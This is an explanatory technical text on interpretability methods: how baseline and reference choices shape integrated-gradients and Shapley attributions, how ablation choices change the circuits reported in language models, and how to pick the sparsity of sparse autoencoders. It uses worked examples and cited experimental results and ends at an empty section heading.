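The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, so users can check whether they took enough steps by comparing the computed sum with this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The check can't show whether the baseline is a good choice, because completeness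 holds for every baseline.

For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), the line from the baseline (0, 0) runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is the value of $x_2$, which averages 1/2 along this line, and $x_1$ changes by 1, so its attribution is 1/2. With the baseline (0, 1), $x_2$ equals 1 along the whole line, so $x_1$ gets 1, and $x_2$ gets 0 because it doesn't change.

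| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row correctly divides the same total of 1. The baseline (0, 1) lacks only the first feature, so that feature gets all the credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, but all three baselines here have an output of exactly zero, so this advice doesn't help choose between them. They also say a baseline should contain no signal, and suggest a black image for photographs and a vector of zeros for text. This condition is harder to apply because someone has to decide what counts as no signal.

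### Why a black baseline misses black pixels

If a pixel is black and the baseline is black, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, and so is the attribution, however strongly the model depends on that pixel. By completeness, the credit then goes to other pixels. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show a photograph of a killer whale in which the black parts of the animal get almost no credit. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. The paper's medical example is a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar would get no credit for the predicted risk.

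Multiplying the gradient by the input has the same blind spot because it is equivalent to integrated gradients with one step and a baseline of zeros (*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, 2026). A baseline of zeros is not always black, though. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so black is −1 and zero is mid-grey. Users should view the baseline as an image rather than rely on its name.

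Black is still a common reference. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) used it for every path-based method they compared in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, citing standard practice.

### Blurred, random and averaged baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives, each with a drawback of its own:

| Baseline | What the attributions describe | Drawback |
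|---|---|---|
| Most distant valid image | The change from a near-opposite of the input | The baseline still contains a lot of information about the input |
| Blurred copy | The effect of fine detail | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
| Random noise | The change from an image without objects | Some pixels match the noise by chance |
| Many training images, averaged | The change from typical data | It takes more samples to converge |

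Averaging over random baselines removes the chance matches, but it also makes the attributions depend on the distribution of baselines. In the example above, if 80% of the baselines are (0, 1) and 20% are (1, 0), the averaged attributions are 0.8 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$. The first feature gets more credit because it is 0 in most of the baselines.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by running deletion tests on 1,000 photographs. Training images and uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test blurred the removed pixels, which suggests that a baseline scores better when it and the test represent missing pixels the same way. Sturmfels and colleagues declined to name a best baseline.

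The choice of baseline can have a large effect on the score. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored ordinary integrated gradients on 500 photographs with a measure that combines insertion and deletion. The score was 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

Several recent methods use an image generator to produce a baseline for each photograph and a curved path from the baseline to the photograph. Kavak and Wachinger examined the effects of the baseline and the path separately. Changing the path between fixed endpoints only moves credit between pixels, while changing the baseline also changes the total credit. They straightened the paths, then shuffled the generated baselines between photographs, and finally replaced the generator with Gaussian noise clipped to the pixel range.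 Straightening clearly helped with one generator and made no consistent difference with the other. Shuffling improved the deletion score in all 12 settings, so matching each baseline to its photograph did not help on that test.

These are their average scores over three collections of images and two classifiers:

| Baseline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
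| Black | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Training images | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| Generated, with a curved path (better generator) | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One image of Gaussian noise | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Sixteen images of Gaussian noise | 0.090 | 0.458 |

These results are good evidence against using black or spending extra computation on a generator, but weaker evidence for noise over training images. The last row used 1,600 gradient steps per photograph, compared with a nominal 100 for most other methods. With a single noise image, noise did better than training images on deletion but worse on insertion. The tests also replaced removed pixels with the average colour of the training photographs, which is probably close to the mid-grey on which the noise is centred. They may therefore favour noise for the same reason that a blurring test favours a blurred baseline.

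### Baselines that stand for a particular contrast

Noise is a poor reference when the user has a definite alternative in mind. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus as an image. Some disorders show up as an absence of normal pressure, so the diseased region has low values and almost exactly matches a baseline of zeros. The researchers instead used a generated healthy version of each patient's image as the baseline.

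On manometry, the share of attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased was 85% with a baseline of zeros, 83% with averaged training images and 72% with the best generated baseline. On chest X-rays, it was 92% with zeros, 87% with a blurred copy of the image and 85% with the best generated baseline. On brain scans, it fell from 65% with zeros to 60% with the best generated baseline. Most of the attribution still fell outside the marked region, though some of that may be correct, since a classifier can use evidence that no doctor has marked. A generated baseline can also hide such evidence. If the healthy version of an X-ray keeps the hospital's label in the corner, the label gets no attribution even when the classifier relies on it.

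Geiger and colleagues found that a healthy version of the same image worked better than healthy images of other people, while Kavak and Wachinger found no benefit from matching. The results are compatible because the matched baselines in the photograph experiments were noise, and the scores measured how strongly pixels affected the classifier. A matched medical image cancels out the patient's ordinary anatomy, which is what a doctor wants when asking how a scan differs from a healthy one.

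Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose a general rule instead. They argue that an input is neutral when the model scores the classes equally, so the baseline should lie on the decision boundary. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and picks one for each input. Such a baseline suits questions such as what separates an approved applicant from a borderline one. It differs from the neutral baseline in the earlier advice, which has almost no evidence for the class.

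Different points on the boundary can give different attributions, though. Suppose the model $x_1 x_2$ approves anyone who scores above 0.5. The points (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) both lie on the boundary, but for the input (1, 1), the first gives all the credit to $x_1$ and the second gives it all to $x_2$. The result therefore depends on the rule for picking a point, and Morasso and colleagues tested their rule only on synthetic data.

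An average input is another popular compromise, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that a physical system may never be in its mean state, so a model trained on real states may behave oddly on that input. The paper also sees an advantage in having to name a baseline, because the baseline defines the question that the explanation answers.

### How Shapley values fill in missing features

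A Shapley value averages the difference a feature makes when someone reveals the features to the model one at a time, in random order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is the set already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the output when the model knows only $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. In game theory $v(S)$ is simply what a group of players can earn. For a model, someone has to decide how to fill in the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare three ways:

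| Filling | Definition of $v(S)$ | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| From one baseline | $f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}})$ | Baseline Shapley |
| Independent | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$ | Marginal, interventional, random-baseline |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Observational |

With a single baseline, Shapley values for $x_1 x_2$ match integrated gradients in all three rows of the earlier table, but the two methods can differ for other functions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1 and 0, while Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2.

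Independent filling takes the missing values from rows of background data, regardless of the known features. Chen and colleagues note that this is the same as averaging baseline Shapley values over the data. Conditional filling uses only values that occur with the known features. If a person's known height is 195 cm, independent filling may supply a weight of 45 kg, while conditional filling would supply the weights of tall people.

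Janzing and colleagues use a very small example to show the difference. Two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The model outputs the first and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the values of $v$ are:

| Known features | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

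With independent filling, revealing the first feature always raises the output by 0.5 and revealing the second never changes it, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. With conditional filling, knowing the second feature also tells us the first, so whichever is revealed earlier raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. This gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.25.

### A question about the model and a question about the data

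Janzing and colleagues consider the 0.25 for an unused feature a mistake. They distinguish a fact about a person from the number that the software feeds into the model. The number causes the output, and independent filling computes its effect, which is how the output changes when someone changes that number and leaves the other inputs alone. SHAP, the most popular Shapley software, defined $v$ by conditional filling and used independent filling as an approximation. If Janzing and colleagues are right, $v$ should have been defined by independent filling, and approximating conditional filling more closely would make the explanations worse.

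Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real model. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the measurements. Conditional filling gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. This could mislead someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature.

Independent filling also has a weakness, because it runs the model on inputs that never occur. In the example with identical features, the models $x_1$ and $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$ give the same output for every row that can exist, since $x_1 - x_2$ is always zero. But independent filling also runs the second model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its Shapley values at (1, 1) are 5.5 and −5. Conditional filling gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland object to independent filling for this reason in risk management,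 where strongly correlated features can get implausibly large attributions.

The two sides answer different questions. Independent filling shows which inputs the program responds to, including its responses to impossible inputs, while conditional filling shows how much each feature tells us about the prediction, given how features are related in the data. Suppose a bank removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcode. Independent filling correctly gives ethnicity a value of zero, but conditional filling may give it a large value because ethnicity predicts postcode. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that this indirect influence can expose a proxy, as in redlining, where lenders refused whole neighbourhoods.

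Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue for choosing by application in this way, and they tested two cases. For loans, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the top ones to the average, and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. Independent filling did much better. That result was close to guaranteed, because the model was linear before its final conversion to a probability. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, independent filling gives

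$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i) ,$$

which is exactly the amount by which the output falls when feature $i$ is set to its average. The test and the attribution measure the same thing. It shows that independent filling suits an applicant who can change one input at a time, but it couldn't have come out the other way.

In their second, more informative case, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 at random, and simulated a drug response from those 40 plus noise. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes because it credited genes that the model had dropped in favour of a correlated one.

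However, conditional values do not identify causes in the world, because a gene with no effect on the response still gets credit if it is correlated with one that has an effect. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) concludes from such cases that conditional filling is fundamentally flawed and that nobody should use it with correlated features. This objection applies to reading the values causally, but not to using them to find which measurements are informative. Identifying causes requires assumptions about how the features affect one another, which *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats as a separate input to the calculation.

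### Choosing the background data

Independent filling still requires choosing whose data to use, and the formula for linear models shows that this choice can change the sign of an attribution. Suppose a credit score rises by one point for every extra $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. If the background is all applicants, whose average income is $50,000, income gets −10. If the background is people in the same occupation, whose average income is $35,000, income gets +5. Both numbers are correct, because the applicant earns less than the average applicant but more than the average person in that occupation.

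The choice of reference group is part of defining what the attributions measure. The number of rows drawn from the group affects how precisely the attributions are estimated, so users can increase it until they stabilize.

Conditional filling also requires choosing which rows count as matches, because the data may contain few or no rows that match the known features exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every value of the input is unique in the data, the only matching row is the input itself, and all features get equal attributions regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. They also tried counting rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as matches, and the two thresholds gave different attributions. A user who wants conditional values should therefore vary the matching rule as well.

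### Ablating parts of a language model

Researchers who study the inside of a language model often look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is enough to perform some task. They overwrite the activations of everything else and check whether the model still succeeds, or overwrite the circuit and check whether it fails. The value they write in is a reference like any other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the common options:

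| Ablation | What replaces the activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros |
| Mean | Its average over a set of reference prompts |
| Resample | Its value on a different prompt |
| Gaussian noise | Its value after adding noise to the representations of the input tokens |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the model's performance least |

Suppose one number in a component's output averages 5 over the reference prompts, and is 6 on the current prompt and 4 on another. Zero ablation changes it by 6, mean ablation by 1 and resampling from the other prompt by 2. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both the average and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If later layers have adapted to a value near 5, setting it to zero can break the model even when the component carries no information about the prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes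 that there is no reason to think zero is neutral for a component.

Resampling usually relies on swapped prompts. For a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a researcher might swap in other names. This changes the activations of components that track which name to produce, but barely changes those of components that detect that a name should come next. The second group therefore appears to do nothing, just as a black pixel does against a black baseline. The swapped prompt has to differ from the original only in what the researcher wants to study.

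Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared swapped prompts with Gaussian noise and found that the two could lead to different conclusions about which components matter. They preferred swapped prompts because noise can push the model into states that don't occur in normal use. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that small changes in the ablation method could greatly change how well a circuit seemed to reproduce the full model. They concluded that the choice of ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform.

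### How ablation choices change the circuits reported

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits in newer models by resampling from swapped prompts, then tested some of them with mean ablation. On a task about code documentation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the reference grows with the share of connections ablated. If so, the success of the smallest and most appealing circuits depends most on the reference.

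The choice of reference can also determine whether an effect appears at all. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit does better on the band of inputs used to find it than circuits found on other bands. With resampling, the advantage was small but statistically significant in every model ($p \le 0.028$). With mean ablation, it was significant in none ($p$ between 0.09 and 0.21). With zero ablation, it vanished, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. The zero-ablation result supports this only weakly, because accuracy in the larger models collapsed almost completely, leaving little room for one circuit to outperform another. Mean ablation was a fairer test because it left accuracies of 0.14 to 0.68.

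In the same experiments, the unit of ablation also affected accuracy. In models with at least 410 million parameters, zeroing whole components left 35–90% accuracy, while zeroing individual connections left at most 0.5%.

A circuit can also score well for the wrong reason. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little training data, kept only a chosen set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and zeroed the rest. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only one alternative set preserved performance well, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the paper's own circuit. The paper attributes this to two effects: zeroing the other heads can help by removing interference, and heads can duplicate one another's work. Testing what happens both when a circuit is kept alone and when it is removed guards against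 this.

Those two tests can disagree even in the simple model $x_1 x_2$. With (1, 1) as the normal state and (0, 0) as the reference, overwriting either part lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each seems essential, but restoring only one part from the reference state leaves the output at 0, so each seems useless. The Shapley value of 1/2 is the average of the two results. If the model needs only one of the parts, overwriting either changes nothing, and restoring either is enough to recover the output. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), most circuit research starts from the normal run and overwrites activations, so it can miss parts that can substitute for each other.

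Zero ablation is still reasonable for testing whether a model needs a component at all. *Thinking Sparks!* used it this way on certain attention heads in reasoning models, and interpreted a large drop in performance only as evidence that completely removing the heads hurts performance. The paper also chose zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tried often showed little difference between groups of heads. This reason is less convincing, since the true difference may be small, and a reference chosen for its larger effects will tend to exaggerate them.

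### From the question to the reference

| What the user wants to know | Reference |
|---|---|
| What in this photograph supports the label? | Many noise or training images, averaged |
| How does this scan differ from a healthy one? | A healthy version of the same scan |
| What separates this applicant from a borderline case? | A chosen point on the decision boundary |
| Which inputs make this score differ from those of a certain group? | Independent filling, with that group as background |
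| Which features are informative about the prediction, even indirectly? | Conditional filling |
| Does the model need this component at all? | Zero ablation |
| Does the component's variation between prompts matter? | Mean ablation over those prompts |
| Which components carry the difference between two prompts? | Resampling from the swapped prompt |

Before running the method, the user should run the model on the reference, or on a sample of references, and report the output. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between that output and the output for the input being explained, so if the reference already scores nearly as high as the input, there is little difference to explain.

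The user should also list what the input and the reference have in common, because features that are the same in both get no credit in the explanation. An X-ray and its reference might both include the hospital's label, and a prompt and its swapped version might have the same grammar. If a shared feature could matter, the user can test whether it does with a second reference that lacks it.

Finally, it helps to repeat the analysis with another reference that fits the question equally well and to report any differences between the results. The other reference could be a different set of names or a new sample of applicants from the same group.

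## Choosing how sparse a sparse autoencoder should be

Researchers use widely different values of L0, the average number of latents that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) activates per token. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), for example, compared SAEs at six L0 values from about 50 to about 820. There is evidence that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong latents, so the choice matters.

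### How each type of SAE sets its sparsity

The original design uses an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations. Suppose the decoder directions are at right angles and one latent would rebuild the activation best with a value of $a$. If the SAE gives it the value $f$ instead, the latent adds $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ to the loss, which is smallest at

$$f = \max\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right).$$

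With $\lambda = 0.4$, an activation that should be 0.15 becomes zero, which is the purpose of the penalty. But an activation that should be 1 also falls to 0.8, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* found that shrinkage gets worse as $\lambda$ rises. Raising $\lambda$ to get a sparser SAE therefore also distorts the strength of the latents that remain.

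Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by keeping the same latents active and finding the activation values that best reconstructed the input. The new values tended to be higher than the originals in L1 SAEs but showed no bias in TopK SAEs. Using the new values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two types, so the L1 penalty probably leads to worse directions as well as weaker activations.

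It is also hard to reach a chosen L0 by adjusting the L1 coefficient. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained SAEs on the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations, with a target of 20 to 50 active latents. A coefficient of 0.0002 gave an L0 of 7,941, 0.1 gave 2,957, and 10 gave 7.5. With rescaled activations, coefficients of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.15 gave L0s of 43, 53 and 31, so a larger coefficient did not always make the SAE sparser.

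TopK has no penalty, so it avoids both problems. But it gives every token the same limit, however much or little the token contains, a weakness Gao and colleagues acknowledge. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so with four tokens and $k = 2$, it could give one token four latents, another two, and the other two one each. After training, the researcher replaces the batch rule with a single threshold for all latents, so that a token's explanation doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

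JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, still needs a penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a version with the penalty

$$\lambda_s \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,|a_i|\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert_2\right),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}$ is the latent's decoder direction and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1. With $c = 4$ and a direction of length one, an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.38, an activation of 1 contributes 0.999, and an activation of 5 contributes practically the same. The sum is therefore close to a count of the clearly active latents, and it puts almost no pressure on strong ones to shrink.

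| Type | What the user sets | When a latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Penalty coefficient | Its score is positive |
| TopK | Limit per token | Its score is among the token's $k$ highest |
| BatchTopK | Average per token | Its score is above one threshold shared by all latents |
| JumpReLU | Penalty coefficient | Its score is above its own threshold |

Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, are closely related to JumpReLU. One part of the encoder decides which latents are active, another estimates how strongly, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first part. This removed the shrinkage, and Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for similar reconstruction quality.

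### The plot of sparsity against reconstruction

Researchers usually compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the type with the lower curve. They reason that an SAE should describe an activation both briefly and accurately, so if two SAEs use the same number of latents, the one with less error gives a better description. The comparison has to hold L0 fixed because any SAE reconstructs better when it can use more latents. Gao and colleagues found that TopK clearly beat the L1 design on this test.

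The plot can rank types of SAE, but it doesn't indicate which L0 to use. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k} .$$

An error of 1 corresponds to always guessing the average activation. With 131,072 latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 at $k = 32$, 0.34 at 128 and 0.27 at 512. The error falls smoothly as $k$ increases, with no bend to suggest where to stop.

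Gao and colleagues also scored their GPT-2 SAEs in other ways, since they did not regard a better curve as the goal. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, they found the single latent that best predicted the answer. These predictions improved as $k$ rose and then got worse. Simple descriptions were a better match for the text that activates a latent when $k$ was low. Switching off one latent affected fewer of the model's possible next tokens as $k$ rose, until $k$ reached 512, which is close to the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation. The best $k$ therefore depended on the measure, and none of these measures could show whether the latents matched the model's own features.

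### A small case in which the wrong latents win

An example with two features shows how reconstruction error can favour the wrong latents. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be directions of length one at right angles. Half of all tokens contain both features, an eighth contain only $e_1$, an eighth contain only $e_2$, and a quarter contain neither, so the average token has 1.25 features. The table gives the expected squared error of three possible dictionaries, each with two latents whose activations cannot be negative:

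| Dictionary | One active latent allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: $e_1$ and $e_2$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixed: $e_1$ and $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Overshooting: $e_1 - 0.3e_2$ and $e_2 - 0.3e_1$, scaled to length one | 0.80 | 0 |

With one active latent, the correct dictionary has to leave out a feature whenever both occur, which gives an error of 1 on half of the tokens. The mixed dictionary has a latent for the combination, so it reconstructs those tokens exactly. It also reconstructs tokens with only $e_1$ exactly, and has an error only when $e_2$ occurs alone, which happens on an eighth of the tokens. Its best reconstruction of those tokens is $(e_1+e_2)/2$, with an error of 1/2.

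Training would therefore tend toward the mixed dictionary, because its error is an eighth of the correct dictionary's. Its latents would mislead a researcher, because the latent that points along $e_1$ is active for only a fifth of the tokens that contain $e_1$.

Allowing two active latents reverses the ranking. The correct dictionary now makes no errors, but the mixed dictionary still can't rebuild $e_2$ alone, because that would require subtracting $e_1$ from the combination and activations can't be negative.

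However, the overshooting dictionary also reconstructs every token exactly. For a token with only $e_1$, it activates its first latent and then uses a little of the second to cancel the overshoot. Both latents are therefore active whenever either feature is present, so neither identifies a single feature. Reconstruction error doesn't penalize this. The two dictionaries differ only in how many latents they use: the correct one averages 1.25 per token and the overshooting one 1.5. BatchTopK can set the average to exactly 1.25, and the correct dictionary is then the only pair of latents with zero error.

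### Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on artificial data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found both kinds of failure in SAEs they trained on artificial activations. Their smaller experiment had five features and a true L0 of 2, and one feature, $f_0$, tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latent for each of the other four features also included some of $f_0$, but none of the other three.

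When the researchers made $f_0$ tend to occur without the other features, those four latents absorbed a negative amount of $f_0$. They expect this to be common in language models, because most pairs of topics rarely appear together. For example, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative amount of Harry Potter just because the two rarely appear together. The mixing increased as the correlation grew stronger and as L0 fell. When L0 was below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

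To prove that training moves away from the correct dictionary when L0 is too low, they tilt the latent for feature $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$. If $j$ is absent or its own latent is active, the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. If $j$ is present but the limit has excluded its latent, the tilt recovers part of the missing feature, and the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. For a small enough tilt, the gain is larger than the cost. At the correct dictionary, the slope of the expected error $\mathcal{L}$ is

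$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] ,$$

where $A$ is the event that latent $i$ is active while the limit excludes the latent for a feature $j$ that is present, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. In the two-feature example, tilting the second latent by a tenth towards $e_1$ lowers the error from 0.5 to 0.40.

Because the strengths are positive, the theorem's formula always predicts positive mixing, even between features that are independent or tend to occur apart. But the trained SAEs showed no mixing between independent features, and negative mixing between features that tended to occur apart. The difference probably arises because the proof leaves out the bias terms of a real SAE, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature. The theorem does establish that the correct dictionary is unstable in the simplified case,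 but the evidence for negative mixing comes from the experiments.

The larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures that reconstructed the data equally well.

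Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the 50 correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE, whose latents were wrong, had an error of 2.73. The trained SAE had the lower error at every L0 below 11. A training method that found the correct features would therefore look worse on the usual plot than one that didn't. This undermines the plot as a test of quality at low L0, where researchers most often use it.

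In another experiment, L0 changed during training. When it started at 20 and gradually fell to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features. When it started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end, so it is safer to start with L0 too high than too low.

### Measuring how similar the latents are

For real models, which come with no list of correct features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents have absorbed some of the same feature, their decoder directions should resemble one another. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the SAE's $h$ latents:

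$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j} \left|\cos\left(W_{\text{dec},i},\, W_{\text{dec},j}\right)\right| .$$

If two latents for unrelated features have absorbed amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a third feature, their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, so two latents that have absorbed 0.3 each have a cosine similarity of 0.09. In the two-feature example, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is 0 for the correct dictionary, 0.71 for the mixed one and 0.55 for the overshooting one.

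In the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near the true L0 when the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which made the features overlap. When they gave the SAE only 25 latents, the minimum moved to 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features are active on average. The best L0 therefore depends on the dictionary size, so a user can't carry it over from an SAE of another size.

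A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ doesn't prove that the latents are right. For example, $(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e_2-e_1)/\sqrt{2}$ both mix the features $e_1$ and $e_2$, but they are orthogonal, so their similarity is 0. The measure only detects mixing that makes latents overlap, so it is better for identifying bad SAEs than for confirming good ones.

### Results in language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso next trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to recognise a labelled concept from a few latents, such as 16. A high score means those few latents are enough to identify the concept. Their benchmark has more than 100 such tasks.

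In the Llama model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0, dropped as L0 increased, and then stayed nearly flat over a long range. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ started to climb steeply as L0 fell below about 200, and probing scores peaked at about the same L0. The agreement is meaningful because $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses no labels and the probing test doesn't measure the similarity of the decoder directions.

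The evidence for a precise value of 200 is weaker. In the artificial data, the rule was to take the minimum. In Gemma's layer 5, the minimum lies somewhere in the flat stretch, so the researchers used the bend instead, and they had the probing results to compare it with. A user without labels would have to judge by eye where the bend is. Probing also gives higher scores to latents that match concepts people have chosen to label, which may not be the features the model uses.

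Even so, the results are a reason to be wary of very sparse SAEs. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate a correct L0 of 200 to 250. Most of the published SAEs they looked up on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, had an L0 below 100, including many for larger models. They suspect that such low L0s partly explain the disappointing results of steering, in which researchers strengthen a latent to change a model's behaviour. In the two-feature example, strengthening the mixed latent would add both features.

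### Whether one L0 suits every latent

The experiments on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b suggest that a single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly each latent's direction aligned with ordinary training activations. A latent that captures one feature should align with very few of them, so most of these measurements should be close to zero. They were widely spread at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much closer to zero at 200. At 750, most were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group had become very large. The researchers interpret this to mean that some latents had become cleaner while others had begun to mix features.

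If so, per-latent thresholds should help, and some evidence suggests that they do. JumpReLU SAEs lost much less of their probing performance at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs, which use one threshold for all latents. In the artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs reached an L0 close to the true value across a wide range of penalty coefficients. A poor choice of sparsity therefore does less harm with JumpReLU, at least when L0 is too high.

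More realistic artificial data gives less reason to expect one clearly correct L0. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created 16,384 features, with 34 active on average, and arranged many of them in hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45 and checked how well each latent predicted its closest feature. As L0 rose, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but were more often active when those features were absent. The best SAE had an F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, of about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the correct labels averaged 0.97.

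So a good L0 doesn't guarantee good latents, and the choice depends partly on whether false alarms or missed cases matter more. Someone searching text for every sign of deception would accept false alarms and prefer a higher L0, but someone describing a latent from a handful of examples needs most of them to be genuine.

In all the artificial data, the features are also separate directions. Researchers have found features in language models that are not like this, such as circular arrangements for some concepts, and it's not clear how many latents should be active for a circle. An SAE might cover the circle with many latents, each for a short arc, and the number active at once would then depend on how finely the SAE had divided it.

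### Evidence in favour of fewer active latents

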